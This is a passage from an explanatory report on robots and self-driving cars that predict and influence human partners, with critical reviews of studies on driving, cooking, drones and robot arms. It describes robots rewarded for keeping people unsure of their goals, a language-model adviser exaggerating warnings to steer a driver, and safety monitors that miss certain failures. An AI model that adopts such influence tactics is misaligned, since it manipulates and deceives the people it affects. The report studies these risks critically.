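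Ten people played alongside the trained robots. For each kitchen layout and method, the researchers collected 30 games of 400 steps. The robot trained with offline reinforcement learning scored higher than robots that had imitated all the recordings, imitated only the ten best, or practised in a simulator with copies of themselves. In one game, it put a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying and plated the soup. The researchers checked the training data and found the components of this manoeuvre, but not the complete manoeuvre. Some of those components may be partly due to the study's design, since the researchers had rewarded a few players for leaving things on counters.

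Their other evidence of influence in these games is that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. Some of that increase would presumably happen with any competent partner, because a team can't deliver any soup until the first one has cooked.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The robot also estimated its partner's latent strategy from the last few steps of play, so unlike LILI it could respond when the partner changed strategy mid-game. Tomato soups again earned double, and the kitchen layouts let one player block the other. The robot learned to stand between its partner and the onions, and to return to its own work once the partner seemed to be heading for tomatoes. When paired with people, it outscored the robots that did not estimate strategy. Hong and colleagues then paired every robot with a scripted partner that always took onions, and all the robots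 scored about the same. If the best robot had just been better at cooking, it should have kept its lead, so its advantage with people probably came from changing what they did.

Whether the partner's behaviour needed changing depends on how the game is scored. A player who treats all soups alike may be playing well by the standard rules, and becomes "suboptimal" only when the researchers make tomatoes worth more. Hong and colleagues call influence a double-edged sword because a robot with better information can coach people, but one with the wrong objective will push them towards worse choices just as effectively.

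### Changing what someone believes about a robot arm

The eight numbers in LILI's strategy have no set meaning, so a robot can learn which strategy pays without finding out whether the person has understood anything. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, model the person's beliefs explicitly. The person has an internal model $\theta_H$, for example a guess about how strongly a robot arm responds to commands, and acts more or less optimally given that guess. Each new observation changes it:

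$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L\big(\theta_H^0, x^{0:t+1}, u_H^{0:t}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the history of the arm's states, $u_H$ is the history of the person's commands, and $f_L$ is the rule by which the person learns. Psychologists have proposed several forms for this rule. Tian and colleagues fit a neural network to recordings of people getting used to an unfamiliar robot rather than choose one. They can't observe people's beliefs, so they search for the network whose predicted beliefs make the recorded commands most likely. To keep the search feasible, they assume that the arm moves according to linear equations and that the person's reward is quadratic, which gives an exact formula for how a person with a given belief would act.

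The robot can then plan over the person's beliefs as well as the arm's position. For teaching, its reward is

$$r_R = -\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises any difference between the person's belief and the true value $\theta^*$. The second penalises any difference between the person's command and the command $u$ that the arm carries out. During the study, the arm carried out an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's.

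Twelve people supplied data by learning to steer the arm without help. Ten others used a finger in front of a webcam to guide it to four goals in a diamond pattern. Software gave the arm a consistent bias in one of two directions. Each participant practised with teaching for one bias and without it for the other, for three runs of about a minute each. The teaching robot began by exaggerating the bias, so that people would notice it and compensate sooner. With teaching, participants' commands were significantly closer to optimal than without it ($F(1,19) = 12.943$, $p = 0.001$). In the survey, however, participants did not report performing better ($p = 0.689$) or understanding the arm better ($p = 0.299$) with teaching. Tian and colleagues suggest that participants had too little time with each robot to notice the difference.

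This is a clear, though small, case of influence that serves the person. All the participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers measured their commands while the robot was still adding its own, so the result shows better steering during the lesson but is little evidence of what people would retain without the robot's input. This influence is less transparent than ordinary teaching. The model assumes that the person thinks the robot contributes nothing to the movement, and the robot gives people a more accurate belief by briefly exaggerating its behaviour.

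The same method can change what a person wants. In a simulation, a person steers the robot's arm towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has space. The robot is rewarded only for putting the object in the right tray with little intervention. Tian and colleagues state that the experiment assumes "the robot knows best". Because the robot's model predicts that the person's goal can shift, the robot pushes hard at the start, the simulated person adopts its choice of tray, and it can then intervene less. A robot that assumes the goal is fixed eventually stops resisting and carries out the person's commands.

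### Seeing a merge and making one

Car companies have far more data than any of these experiments. Their traffic logs contain many millions of cases where one car did something and another did something next.

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a response model at Waymo, the self-driving company, on logs equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. For each scene, they picked one car at random, gave the network the path that car went on to take, and trained it to predict the paths of the surrounding cars. Including the chosen car's path reduced the average prediction error by about 10%. At planning time, the robot's intended path replaces the recorded one.

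They also use the network to measure how much car A's path influences car B, based on how much B's predicted paths shift when the network is given a particular path for A. Averaging over A's possible paths gives an "interactivity score", which works well for finding scenes where cars affect each other. But A's score for influencing B always equals B's score for influencing A. The score can therefore show that two cars' movements are related, but not which driver was reacting to the other, which a planner needs to know.

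An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose half of all drivers are accommodating and brake 90% of the time when someone cuts in on them, while the other half are stubborn and brake 30% of the time. Human drivers are fairly good at telling the two apart, perhaps because accommodating drivers hang back a little, so 80% of human merges happen in front of accommodating drivers. The log doesn't record the cues that human drivers use to tell them apart. A robot then merges in front of drivers at random.

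| | Accommodating drivers who brake | Stubborn drivers who brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 merges by people | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |
| 100 merges by the robot | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 |

A network trained on the log correctly learns that 78% of drivers brake when someone merges in front of them. When the robot merges, only 60% brake, because some of the braking in the log reflects how people chose when to merge. Suppose the robot scores 5 points when the driver brakes, loses 10 when it has to abort, and scores 0 for waiting. Based on the network's estimate, merging should gain 1.7 points on average, but it actually loses 1. More logs of the same kind would only make the 78% estimate more precise, without bringing it closer to 60%.

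*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) describes this as the difference between observing an action and intervening to cause it. In the notation of causal inference, the log gives $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{merge})$, while the planner needs $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{merge}))$, the probability of braking when the robot merges regardless of what would normally lead a driver to merge.

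Tang and colleagues give an example that doesn't depend on hidden types of driver. Two simulated cars approach a crossing point from 15 metres away, the human's at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. In the traffic that supplies the predictions, both cars follow the same human-like rule and give way to whichever will arrive first, so the slower car usually yields. The robot considers speeding up hard to get through first. In that traffic, a slower car that sped up like this was probably responding to a faster one that had already begun to brake. Conditioned on the robot's whole plan, the model therefore predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When they simulated the robot carrying out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, or braked much later than predicted.

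The conditional model in effect describes a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance. Sadigh made this assumption deliberately, but here it enters unintentionally through the training data. Ordinary testing tends to hide it because the test log records the same kind of traffic as the training log. On such a log, a model that uses clues from the robot's future path will always look more accurate than one that correctly predicts the effects of an intervention.

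Tang and colleagues propose a test that checks more than accuracy. A driver can't react to something the robot hasn't done yet, so the later part of the robot's path shouldn't help predict the driver's earlier movements. They divide the path into segments and measure how much each one contributes to the prediction of the driver's movements in the first moments. They report that Trajectron++, a well-known prediction network, fails the test on real driving data.

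A model must pass this test, but passing does not show that it has learned what changes a driver's behaviour. In the merge example, the driver brakes after the car cuts in, so the 78% figure uses no knowledge of the future and would pass. The same limit applies to the 2026 planners by Mustafa and colleagues and by Distelzweig and colleagues, which generate other cars' movements one step at a time. Tolstaya and colleagues had avoided this design because errors can build up from step to step. It can prevent early reactions to later moves, provided each step uses only the part of the robot's path already driven, but a step-by-step network trained on human merges still learns from drivers whom other people chose to merge in front of.

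The source of the data matters for the other methods too. LILI chooses its own actions while it learns, so its data show the effects of those actions. The cooking robot learns from other players' choices. If those players tended to leave plates beside partners who were already about to serve, the 12 points in the earlier example would be too high. This is less of a problem than with a traffic log because the recordings include the positions of both players and every object. The teaching robot's training data included no reactions to an exaggerated bias, so its designers had to find out in the study whether exaggeration worked.

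To learn the 60% directly, a robot car would have to cut in on drivers at random and count how many brake. Tang and colleagues rule this out as expensive and dangerous. The alternative is to record whatever human drivers notice before they merge. If the log showed which drivers were hanging back, the network could predict a 90% chance of braking for one driver and 30% for another, and the robot could choose its gap as people do.

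## What happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong?

A response model can go wrong in more than one way, for example by learning from a traffic log that overstates how often drivers brake. Such errors matter more to a response-based planner than to a conventional one. A conventional planner moves only into space it expects to be empty anyway, while a response-based planner also moves into space that will be empty only if the other driver reacts as predicted.

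Google's self-driving car project had an early accident of this kind. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016) reports that on 14 February 2016, one of the project's cars hit the side of a bus in Mountain View, California, after encountering sandbags at the corner where it was going to turn right. Nobody was hurt. TechRadar's *Google's self-driving car just lost its squeaky-clean record* quotes Google's account, in which the car and its test driver both predicted that the bus would give way because the car was in front. Google imagined that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident* reports that Google then adjusted its software to predict that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield.

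### Merging in front of the wrong driver

In the earlier merge example, the robot moves a distance $m$ into the lane of a driver with caution $k = 3$, who brakes by $3m$. Suppose the robot still assumes $k = 3$ but meets a driver with $k = 1/3$, who minds crowding much less and brakes by only $m$.

| | Robot that assumes $k = 3$ | Robot that knows $k = 1/3$ | Robot that assumes no braking |
|---|---|---|---|
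| Intrusion $m$ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.375 |
| Reward the robot predicts | 5.5 | 2 | 1.125 |
| Reward the robot gets | 1.5 | 2 | 1.62 |
| Crowding that remains | 3 | 2 | 1.125 |

The misinformed robot takes the whole lane, expecting 5.5 points and a remaining crowding of 1, but it gets 1.5 points and a crowding of 3. The robot that treats the driver as a moving obstacle also has a wrong model, but it does slightly better because its error makes it keep back.

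The robot loses more points with the opposite mistake. If it assumes $k = 1/3$ and meets a driver with $k = 3$, it goes only two thirds of the way in and earns about 3.8 instead of a possible 5.5. But the crowding is only 0.67, so the robot misses an opportunity without endangering anyone. In the example, the reward falls smoothly as crowding grows. On a real road, enough crowding makes the cars collide, and only overestimating the driver's caution brings the robot closer to a collision.

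### Why the planner finds the model's mistakes

A model that errs equally in both directions can still do harm, because the planner picks the move with the highest predicted value and so favors moves the model overrates. If the planner chose at random, the errors would do little harm on average. Suppose a robot can merge into any of five gaps, each worth 2 points, and its model independently overrates or underrates each gap by 3 points with equal probability. The chance that the model overrates at least one gap is 31 in 32, so the robot nearly always picks a gap with a predicted value of 5 points and gets 2. A real planner searches through far more than five candidates, which gives it more chances to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

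People sometimes depart from a model in systematic ways. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compared two models of drivers facing risky choices. One treats people as noisily rational, meaning they usually pick the best action but sometimes make mistakes, and the other accounts for how people respond to risk. Participants chose well when the risk was high and often chose badly when it was low. The two models were about equally accurate when people chose rationally, but the risk-aware model was more accurate when they didn't.

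### Assuming that people have reasons

A designer can try to reduce these errors by building in assumptions about how people decide, or by assuming little and collecting more data. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches. Its structured model was the best-reply model from Sadigh's planner, with weights estimated by inverse reinforcement learning. Its black-box model was a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan, without assuming that the driver has any goal.

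All the drivers were simulated, so the researchers could control exactly how each one violated the structured model's assumptions. The robot started behind the other car and valued forward progress ten times as much as that driver did. The researchers designed the scenario so that the robot's best option was to move slightly off the centre of the lane and get the driver to make room.

When the driver matched the structured model exactly, that model outperformed the black box and needed about a hundredth of the data. A black box trained only on a fixed set of recordings never learned to pass. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that planning with the model produced manoeuvres, and therefore reactions, unlike those in the recordings. The black box did much better when the robot alternated between driving with its current model and retraining it on the resulting data, but it could still be inaccurate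 about manoeuvres that the optimiser considered and the robot never carried out.

The researchers then changed the driver in seven ways and compared the structured model with the retrained black box.

| Simulated driver | How it differs from the structured model | Model that earned the robot more |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Has blind spots | Structured |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot angles towards its lane | Structured |
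| Blindspot-protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot | Structured |
| Bounded controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning | Structured |
| Nonisotropic distance | Minds cars beside it more than cars behind it | Structured at first, black box after 900 samples |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Structured at first, black box after 500 samples |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops dead if a car comes within two lengths behind | Black box |

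The first three rows are weaker evidence for the structured model than they look, because the test rarely triggered those drivers' unusual habits. As Choudhury and colleagues point out, a robot passing from behind is almost never in the driver's blind spot, and the two cars started in the same lane, so the lane-prediction rule had no effect. The panicking driver's habit, however, mattered every time the robot came close, and the robot with the structured model barely got round the stationary car.

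With the myopic driver, the robot using the structured model settled on changing lanes completely after about 250 samples, when the robot using the black-box model was still hitting the other car. By 2,500 samples, the black-box robot had learned that it could force the driver out of the lane without fully changing lanes itself. The more accurate model brought the robot a higher reward by making it drive more aggressively.

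So a structured model seems the better choice when data are scarce or conditions change. Models trained on the original driver and tested on altered ones did worse as the alterations grew, but the structured model outperformed the black box at every level of alteration. The black box does better only after the robot has collected enough data by interacting with people it might hit. With either model, the robot still needs to notice during an encounter that its model is failing.

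### Trusting the model less when the driver departs from it

One way to do this is with a *safety monitor*, a separate program that takes over the controls from the planner only when a collision is close to unavoidable. To determine when to step in, the monitor computes an unsafe set, which contains every arrangement of the two cars from which the robot has no guaranteed way to avoid a collision. The traditional calculation assumes that the other driver might do anything physically possible, including trying to crash. This is safe, but it makes the set so large that the monitor aborts merges that most drivers would have accommodated.

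Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, shrink the set by ignoring actions that a response model makes very improbable. They add a confidence parameter $\beta$ to the usual formula for how people choose:

$$P(\mathbf{a}_H \mid s^0, \mathbf{a}_R; \beta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R_H(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H)\big)$$

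At $\beta = 0$, every course of action open to the driver is equally likely. At high values, the driver almost always does what the model predicts. The robot assigns probabilities to three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20) and to whether the driver is leading or following, and updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes the driver. It then discards any course of action with a probability below 0.001 and guards against the full range of steering and acceleration in those that remain.

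An invented case with two values of $\beta$ shows how quickly this can work. Suppose braking is worth one point more to a driver than keeping speed, and the robot assigns a probability of 99.9% to $\beta = 20$ and 0.1% to $\beta = 0.1$. The chance of the driver not braking is then about 0.0005, which is below the threshold, so the monitor ignores it. If the driver then fails to brake once, nearly all the probability moves to $\beta = 0.1$, because a driver with $\beta = 20$ would do that only about twice in a billion times. The robot now puts the chance of not braking at 47%, and the monitor guards against it.

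Tian and colleagues compared this monitor with the worst-case one in simulation, using 20 interactions for each combination of scenario and driver. The table gives the override rate, which is the share of time the monitor was in control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case | Roundabout, confidence-aware | Highway, worst-case | Highway, confidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
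| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, holds constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. With the distracted driver, the confidence-aware monitor went back to guarding against almost everything, as intended. Its gain came from drivers who behaved as the model predicted. With them, the robot's reward at the roundabout rose by about 28%. But only 40 of the confidence-aware runs involved a distracted driver, too few to rule out a collision rate of several per cent.

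When the researchers removed $\beta$ and made the monitor rely completely on its model, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. They also tested a version that kept $\beta$ but used a response model in which people ignore the robot. The robot never collided, but the monitor intervened about as often as the worst-case version because cooperative drivers kept deviating from the model's predictions.

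Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers and checked how often the drivers broke each monitor's limits. Drivers broke the confidence-aware monitor's limits less often than the worst-case monitor's, but they still broke them. This suggests that the confidence-aware monitor is still more cautious than people are with each other. A replay cannot test influence, since the recorded cars do not react to the robot.

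The monitor also does not correct the planner. In these simulations, the planner kept assuming that the driver was a follower with a fixed level of rationality, and the monitor caught the resulting errors.

### Influencing people only with a way out

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, make the safety check part of how the robot chooses its actions. They observe that the most influential actions are often those that can leave a robot with no safe action to take next. Their method, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), aims to let a robot use its influence freely as long as it still has a safe action available.

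The method solves a *reach-avoid game*, in which the robot tries to reach a goal without a collision while an imaginary opponent controls the human and tries to prevent it. Let $c(s)$ be positive when the two are colliding, and let $\ell(s)$ be zero or less when the robot is at a goal. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{c(s),\; \min\big\{\ell(s),\; \min_{a_R}\, \max_{a_H \in \mathcal{A}(\mathbf{a}_R)} V(s')\big\}\Big\}$$

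where $s'$ is the next state. In the innermost part, the robot picks its best action against the most damaging reply in the set $\mathcal{A}$. The next part lets the robot succeed either now or later, and the outer maximum makes any collision along the way a failure. If $V(s)$ is zero or less, the robot can reach a goal safely whatever the human does within $\mathcal{A}$.

A worst-case robot puts every physically possible human action in $\mathcal{A}$. SLIDE uses a conditional prediction network, the kind Tolstaya and colleagues trained on traffic, to include only the actions that are reasonably likely given the robot's plan. If the robot reaching for a bottle makes the human likely to choose a mug instead, actions that lead the human's arm to the bottle may drop out of $\mathcal{A}$, and more of the robot's options count as safe. The state also contains the network's current predictions,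 so the robot can plan for how they will change as it sees more.

Pandya and colleagues tested this with two simulated arms, one standing in for a person, at a table with two mugs and two bottles. The simulated human always aimed for a different type of object from the robot's and switched goals if the robot seemed to be going for the same type. The researchers ran each method 1,000 times.

| Robot | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
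|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Worst-case game | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Game with predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the other robots that solved a game. It had 19 collisions to the worst-case robot's 14, a difference that could easily be chance. In one run, SLIDE reached for a bottle straight away, which made the human switch to a mug, while the worst-case robot waited until the human had moved clear.

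The researchers then changed the simulated human without retraining the robot. Against a stubborn human who never switched goals, SLIDE collided in 1.8% of trials. It tried to influence the human, failed, and after a few moments picked another object. Against a human who always pursued the robot's apparent goal, collisions doubled to 3.8%. This human sometimes took actions that $\mathcal{A}$ excluded because the network gave them too little probability, and the game offers no protection against actions outside that set. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case controller when the predictions become poor, which would add something like Tian and colleagues' confidence check.

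The protection is also approximate within the set, because the researchers trained neural networks to estimate $V$ and did not verify the result. The trials involved no human participants, and most used the same simulated human that the network learned from. The results therefore show that the method can safely exploit a known kind of influence, but they give little evidence of how often real people would fall outside $\mathcal{A}$.

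### Safe for whom, and at whose expense?

These methods protect people from physical harm. In the table-top task, $V$ depends only on collisions and on whether the robot reaches an object, so its value doesn't change if the human wanted the bottle but ended up with the mug. Pandya's doctoral thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), extends the approach to language models and again treats safety as the absence of failures in the physical environment.

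*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a language model advises a driver played by a second language model. The researchers supply the correct manoeuvre, and the adviser learns what wording will get the driver to carry it out. When the driver was assigned an "urgent" persona, the adviser stressed the danger of an obstacle and put the recommended action in capitals, which helped the simulated driver avoid the obstacle. But if the adviser is judged only on whether the driver avoids the obstacle, an exaggerated warning that works scores as well as an accurate one.

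In the merge example, the driver with $k = 3$ brakes hard and loses 6 points to let the robot have the lane. Nobody crashes, so nothing triggers a safety monitor. A confidence-aware monitor gives the robot the most freedom around drivers like this one, because they give way so reliably.

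## Does the influence last when people meet the robot again and again?

A driver who loses out every time a particular car merges has a reason to stop braking for it. A leader-follower planner can't predict this change, because it assumes the same best reply to a manoeuvre however often the driver has encountered it. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested what happens when people meet such a planner dozens of times.

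### Thirty-six meetings with one car

The test used the robot car that gained by slowing people down. The car lost 10 points for a collision, while its model of drivers had them trying to get as far as possible and losing 100 points for a collision. Drivers had far more to lose than the car did, so yielding was their best response in the model.

Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online. They watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone could see their score, which rose with distance and fell if they crashed or left the road.

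The table compares people's first and last encounters. Negative values mean that they yielded less, or got further, at the end.

| Setting | Online: choosing to pass | In person: distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | $Z = -4.583$, $p < 0.001$ | $t(9) = -2.4$, $p < 0.05$ |
| Intersection | $Z = -3.838$, $p < 0.001$ | $t(9) = -3.1$, $p < 0.05$ |
| Roundabout | $Z = -1.155$, $p = 0.248$ | $t(9) = -5.6$, $p < 0.001$ |
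| All three | $Z = -5.798$, $p < 0.001$ | $t(29) = -5.952$, $p < 0.001$ |

The car slowed people down at first, but then they learned to ignore it or get round it. The exception is the online roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at the start. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that people there thought they had the right of way.

The people at the steering wheel might just have become better drivers. The researchers had them practise until they reached expert scores, but only on empty roads, so they could still have been learning how to handle any nearby car. The study had no comparison with a car that did not try to influence them. The online result is more convincing on this point because choosing "pass" from a menu takes no driving skill.

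The car's reward probably made its influence fade faster than it would in ordinary traffic. The car was rewarded only for avoiding crashes and holding people up, and people could see that this lowered their scores. A car that merges once and then drives on gives people less reason to look for a way past it.

### A driver whose rules can change

Latent-strategy methods such as LILI hold fixed the rules by which a person's strategy changes. In their 2025 framework, Sagheb and colleagues let those rules change too:

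$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$
$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$
$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

In the first line, the person's action depends on the scene $s$ and their current strategy $z$. The strategy can change quickly, and $\phi$ is the set of rules for how it changes. A commuter's $z$ might be "defensive" and their $\phi$ might be "turn defensive when that car cuts in". In the last line, $\phi$ can also drift with experience, so that after enough cut-ins it becomes "speed up when that car moves over".

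An invented example shows why a robot could benefit from planning over $\phi$. As in the first merge, the car scores 5 points for pulling in ahead and 2 for dropping in behind. It scores 0 when the driver blocks it. The driver brakes for the car until it has merged ahead in more than three of the last six encounters, and always blocks it after that.

| What the car does over 12 encounters | Merges ahead that succeed | Total score |
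|---|---|---|
| Always tries to pull ahead | 4 | 20 |
| Always drops behind | 0 | 24 |
| Pulls ahead three times, drops behind three times, repeats | 6 | 42 |

A car whose planner predicts that the driver will brake every time ends up doing worse than a car that never pushes. The best of the three cars pushes only some of the time, on a perfectly regular schedule.

To find a plan like this, the robot treats $s$, $z$ and $\phi$ together as the state of one system. Because it can see $s$ but has to infer $z$ and $\phi$ from what the person does, the planning problem is a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*. The robot assigns probabilities to the possible values of $z$ and $\phi$, updates them after each of the person's actions, and chooses its actions for their effect on its total reward across all the encounters. It may give up some reward early to find out what kind of driver the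 person is.

Sagheb and colleagues then recover the earlier methods by simplifying this one. For leader-follower planning, they set $z$ equal to the robot's own plan, as if the person could see it, and drop $\phi$. With nothing hidden, the problem reduces to the nested one in Sadigh's planner. For latent-strategy methods, they hold $\phi$ constant and replace the probabilities with a single best guess. They also have the robot plan as if it will learn everything hidden at the next step, so testing the person has no value in its plan. Both simplifications leave out the slow change seen over the 36 encounters.

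This puts the methods in one notation, but a designer still has to decide what $\phi$ can be. In one simulation, the driver began as a follower, started to lead if the robot had merged ahead in more than three of the last six encounters, and went back to following after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the full method held this driver back more than leader-follower planning did, with fewer collisions. But the robot's model had only two values for $\phi$, leading and following, which matched the simulated driver's two behaviors, and real drivers may behave in ways the designer didn't include.

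In three other simulated tasks (chasing, overtaking and reaching for objects), the researchers compared the full method with a latent-strategy method. Whenever the simulated people changed their rules, the latent-strategy robot had to start learning again. Over 100 encounters, it influenced them less often than the robot using the full method.

Solving the full problem also takes a lot of computation. The robot has to consider how its beliefs might develop after every possible sequence of actions, and each extra person adds another $z$ and another $\phi$. The researchers used an approximate solver for the driving tasks and looked for a method that needed less computation for a flying robot.

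### A bonus for keeping people unsure

Their cheaper version looks only one step ahead at how the person's beliefs will change. Here $\phi$ is the person's belief about what the robot is trying to do, and the robot maximises

$$R_R(s^t, \mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H) + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\phi^{t+1})$$

The first term is the robot's usual reward. In the second, $\mathcal{H}$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the person is sure and highest when all the possibilities seem equally likely. The designer sets $\lambda$, which determines how much reward the robot will give up to keep the person uncertain.

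Suppose someone is 90% sure that a drone will back off when they get close. If it backs off now, they become 95% sure, and the entropy of their belief is 0.29 bits. If it pushes on, they drop to 70%, and the entropy is 0.88 bits. With $\lambda = 4$, the bonus for pushing on is about 2.4 points larger, so the drone will push on even if it gets 2 points less ordinary reward. If the person instead becomes nearly certain that the drone never backs off, the bonus is larger for backing off, so the drone ends up mixing the two actions.

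Roboticists often try to make a robot's goal easy to recognize. Dragan's robot arm, for example, exaggerated its movements so that people could tell sooner what it was reaching for. The bonus does the opposite by rewarding this robot for movements that keep people unsure of its goal. Sagheb and colleagues write that such robots may "mislead" people, and they propose keeping people unsure about, among other things, whether the robot wants to avoid collisions. Whether that is manipulation depends on definitions given later in this report.

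The 2022 paper compared the bonus with two other ways of making the robot unpredictable: adding random noise to its actions, and rewarding it for driving differently from before. The researchers tested each on five kinds of simulated driver. The robot with the belief bonus slowed all five more than the plain leader-follower robot or the noisy one did. The researchers attribute this to people being unable to learn to anticipate the robot. That can't fully explain the result, because three of the five simulated drivers followed fixed rules and learned nothing between encounters. Perhaps the bonus also led the car to manoeuvres that were harder for anyone to get past.

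They then tried the bonus on 11 people sharing a room with a drone. The participants walked back and forth collecting blocks for a tower, and the drone flew across their path. Each person crossed paths 25 times with a leader-follower drone and 25 times with one that used the bonus. The leader-follower drone always gave way once the person came within a certain distance. The drone with the bonus switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance.

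The leader-follower drone spent significantly more time flying backwards to make room ($t(327) = 13.02$, $p < 0.001$). This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the test treats every crossing as a separate piece of evidence, though there were only 11 people. The reported degrees of freedom are also unexplained, since 11 people with 25 crossings each would give 274, not 327. The measure also depends partly on the drone, because one that waits until someone is very close before giving way may spend less time reversing even if that person walks exactly as before.

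The ordinary drone reversed more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant ($t(10) = -1.45$, $p = 0.09$), so the study did not establish that this drone's influence faded either.

### Twenty drivers, 180 encounters each

The largest test of the full method used the driving simulator again. Twenty people, 16 of them men, drove on a highway and through an intersection with three robot cars: one that used leader-follower planning, one that added random noise to the same plans, and one that planned over $z$ and $\phi$. Each participant met each car 30 times in each setting, for a total of 180 encounters. All three cars had the same reward as before, so slowing people down still increased it.

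Sagheb and colleagues report that all three cars influenced people at the start. By the end, participants had found ways around the leader-follower car and the noisy one, but the third car was still slowing them on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection. Across all encounters, people covered less distance with the third car than with either of the others ($p < 0.001$ in both settings). It had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection and about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

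In the survey, participants found the third car harder to predict than the others and felt that they had to change their own driving more. The noisy car's steering and acceleration varied at random, yet people found it easier to predict than the car that planned over $\phi$, since small variations in a merge don't matter much if everyone can see that the merge is coming.

This is the best evidence that a robot can keep its influence over people who are trying to get past it. The statistical tests again count each of a person's encounters separately, so they overstate how much 20 college-age volunteers can tell us about drivers in general. The volunteers also faced the same opponent every time, with no break between encounters, whereas commuters have days to forget or to talk to each other.

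The survey results make the car's success look less attractive for the driver. The car kept its influence by making people adjust to something they could not anticipate, and its only gain was that they did not get as far. The survey included no question about whether people trusted the car.

### Trading influence against trust

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*. Some of them had also worked on the earlier experiments. They were concerned that erratic driving reduces people's trust in a robot, so their controller, BAIT, explicitly weighs influence against trust.

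In BAIT, $\phi$ is a number from 0 (the driver expects the car to assert itself) to 1 (the driver expects it to give way). The strategy $z$ is the set of weights the driver currently puts on concerns such as making progress and avoiding a crash. A driver who expects the car to give way shifts weight towards progress. The robot tracks both variables with a *particle filter*, which keeps a set of guesses and gives more weight to those that fit what the driver does. It keeps 20 guesses for $\phi$ and, for each of these, 50 guesses for $z$.

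When the cars are close enough to be negotiating, the planner adds a cost for the belief that each candidate path would produce:

$$C_{\text{belief}} = \beta\, C_{\text{infl}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$
$$C_{\text{infl}} = w_e\big(1-\mathcal{H}(\phi)\big)^2 + w_d\,\phi^2$$
$$C_{\text{trust}} = w_e\,\mathcal{H}(\phi)^2 + w_d\,(1-\phi)^2$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\phi)$ is 0 when the driver is sure either way and 1 when $\phi$ is one half. In the experiments, the weight $w_e$ on uncertainty was much larger than the weight $w_d$ on the direction of the belief. The influence cost used $w_e = 0.8$ and $w_d = 0.2$, and the trust cost used $w_e = 0.9$ and $w_d = 0.1$.

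| What the driver expects | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly assert itself | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| It could go either way | 0.05 | 0.925 |
| The car will certainly give way | 1 | 0 |

Minimising the influence cost strongly favours a driver who doesn't know what the car will do over one who is sure that it will push in. The formula's "trust" term is really predictability, with a slight preference for seeming accommodating. Safety and the merge itself enter separately. The planner all but discards any path whose predicted task cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds a set limit.

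Mun and colleagues compared three versions. A transparent one used only the trust cost ($\beta = 0$), and a pure-influence one used only the influence cost ($\beta = 1$). The third could switch between the two costs from one merge to the next. It used the influence cost if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or if its estimate of $\phi$ was above 0.7, and the trust cost otherwise.

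Thirty people drove in a simulator with a wheel and pedals while the robot car tried to merge ahead of them, 20 times with each version. They then rated it on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

| Version | Trust | Comfort | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Pure influence | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |

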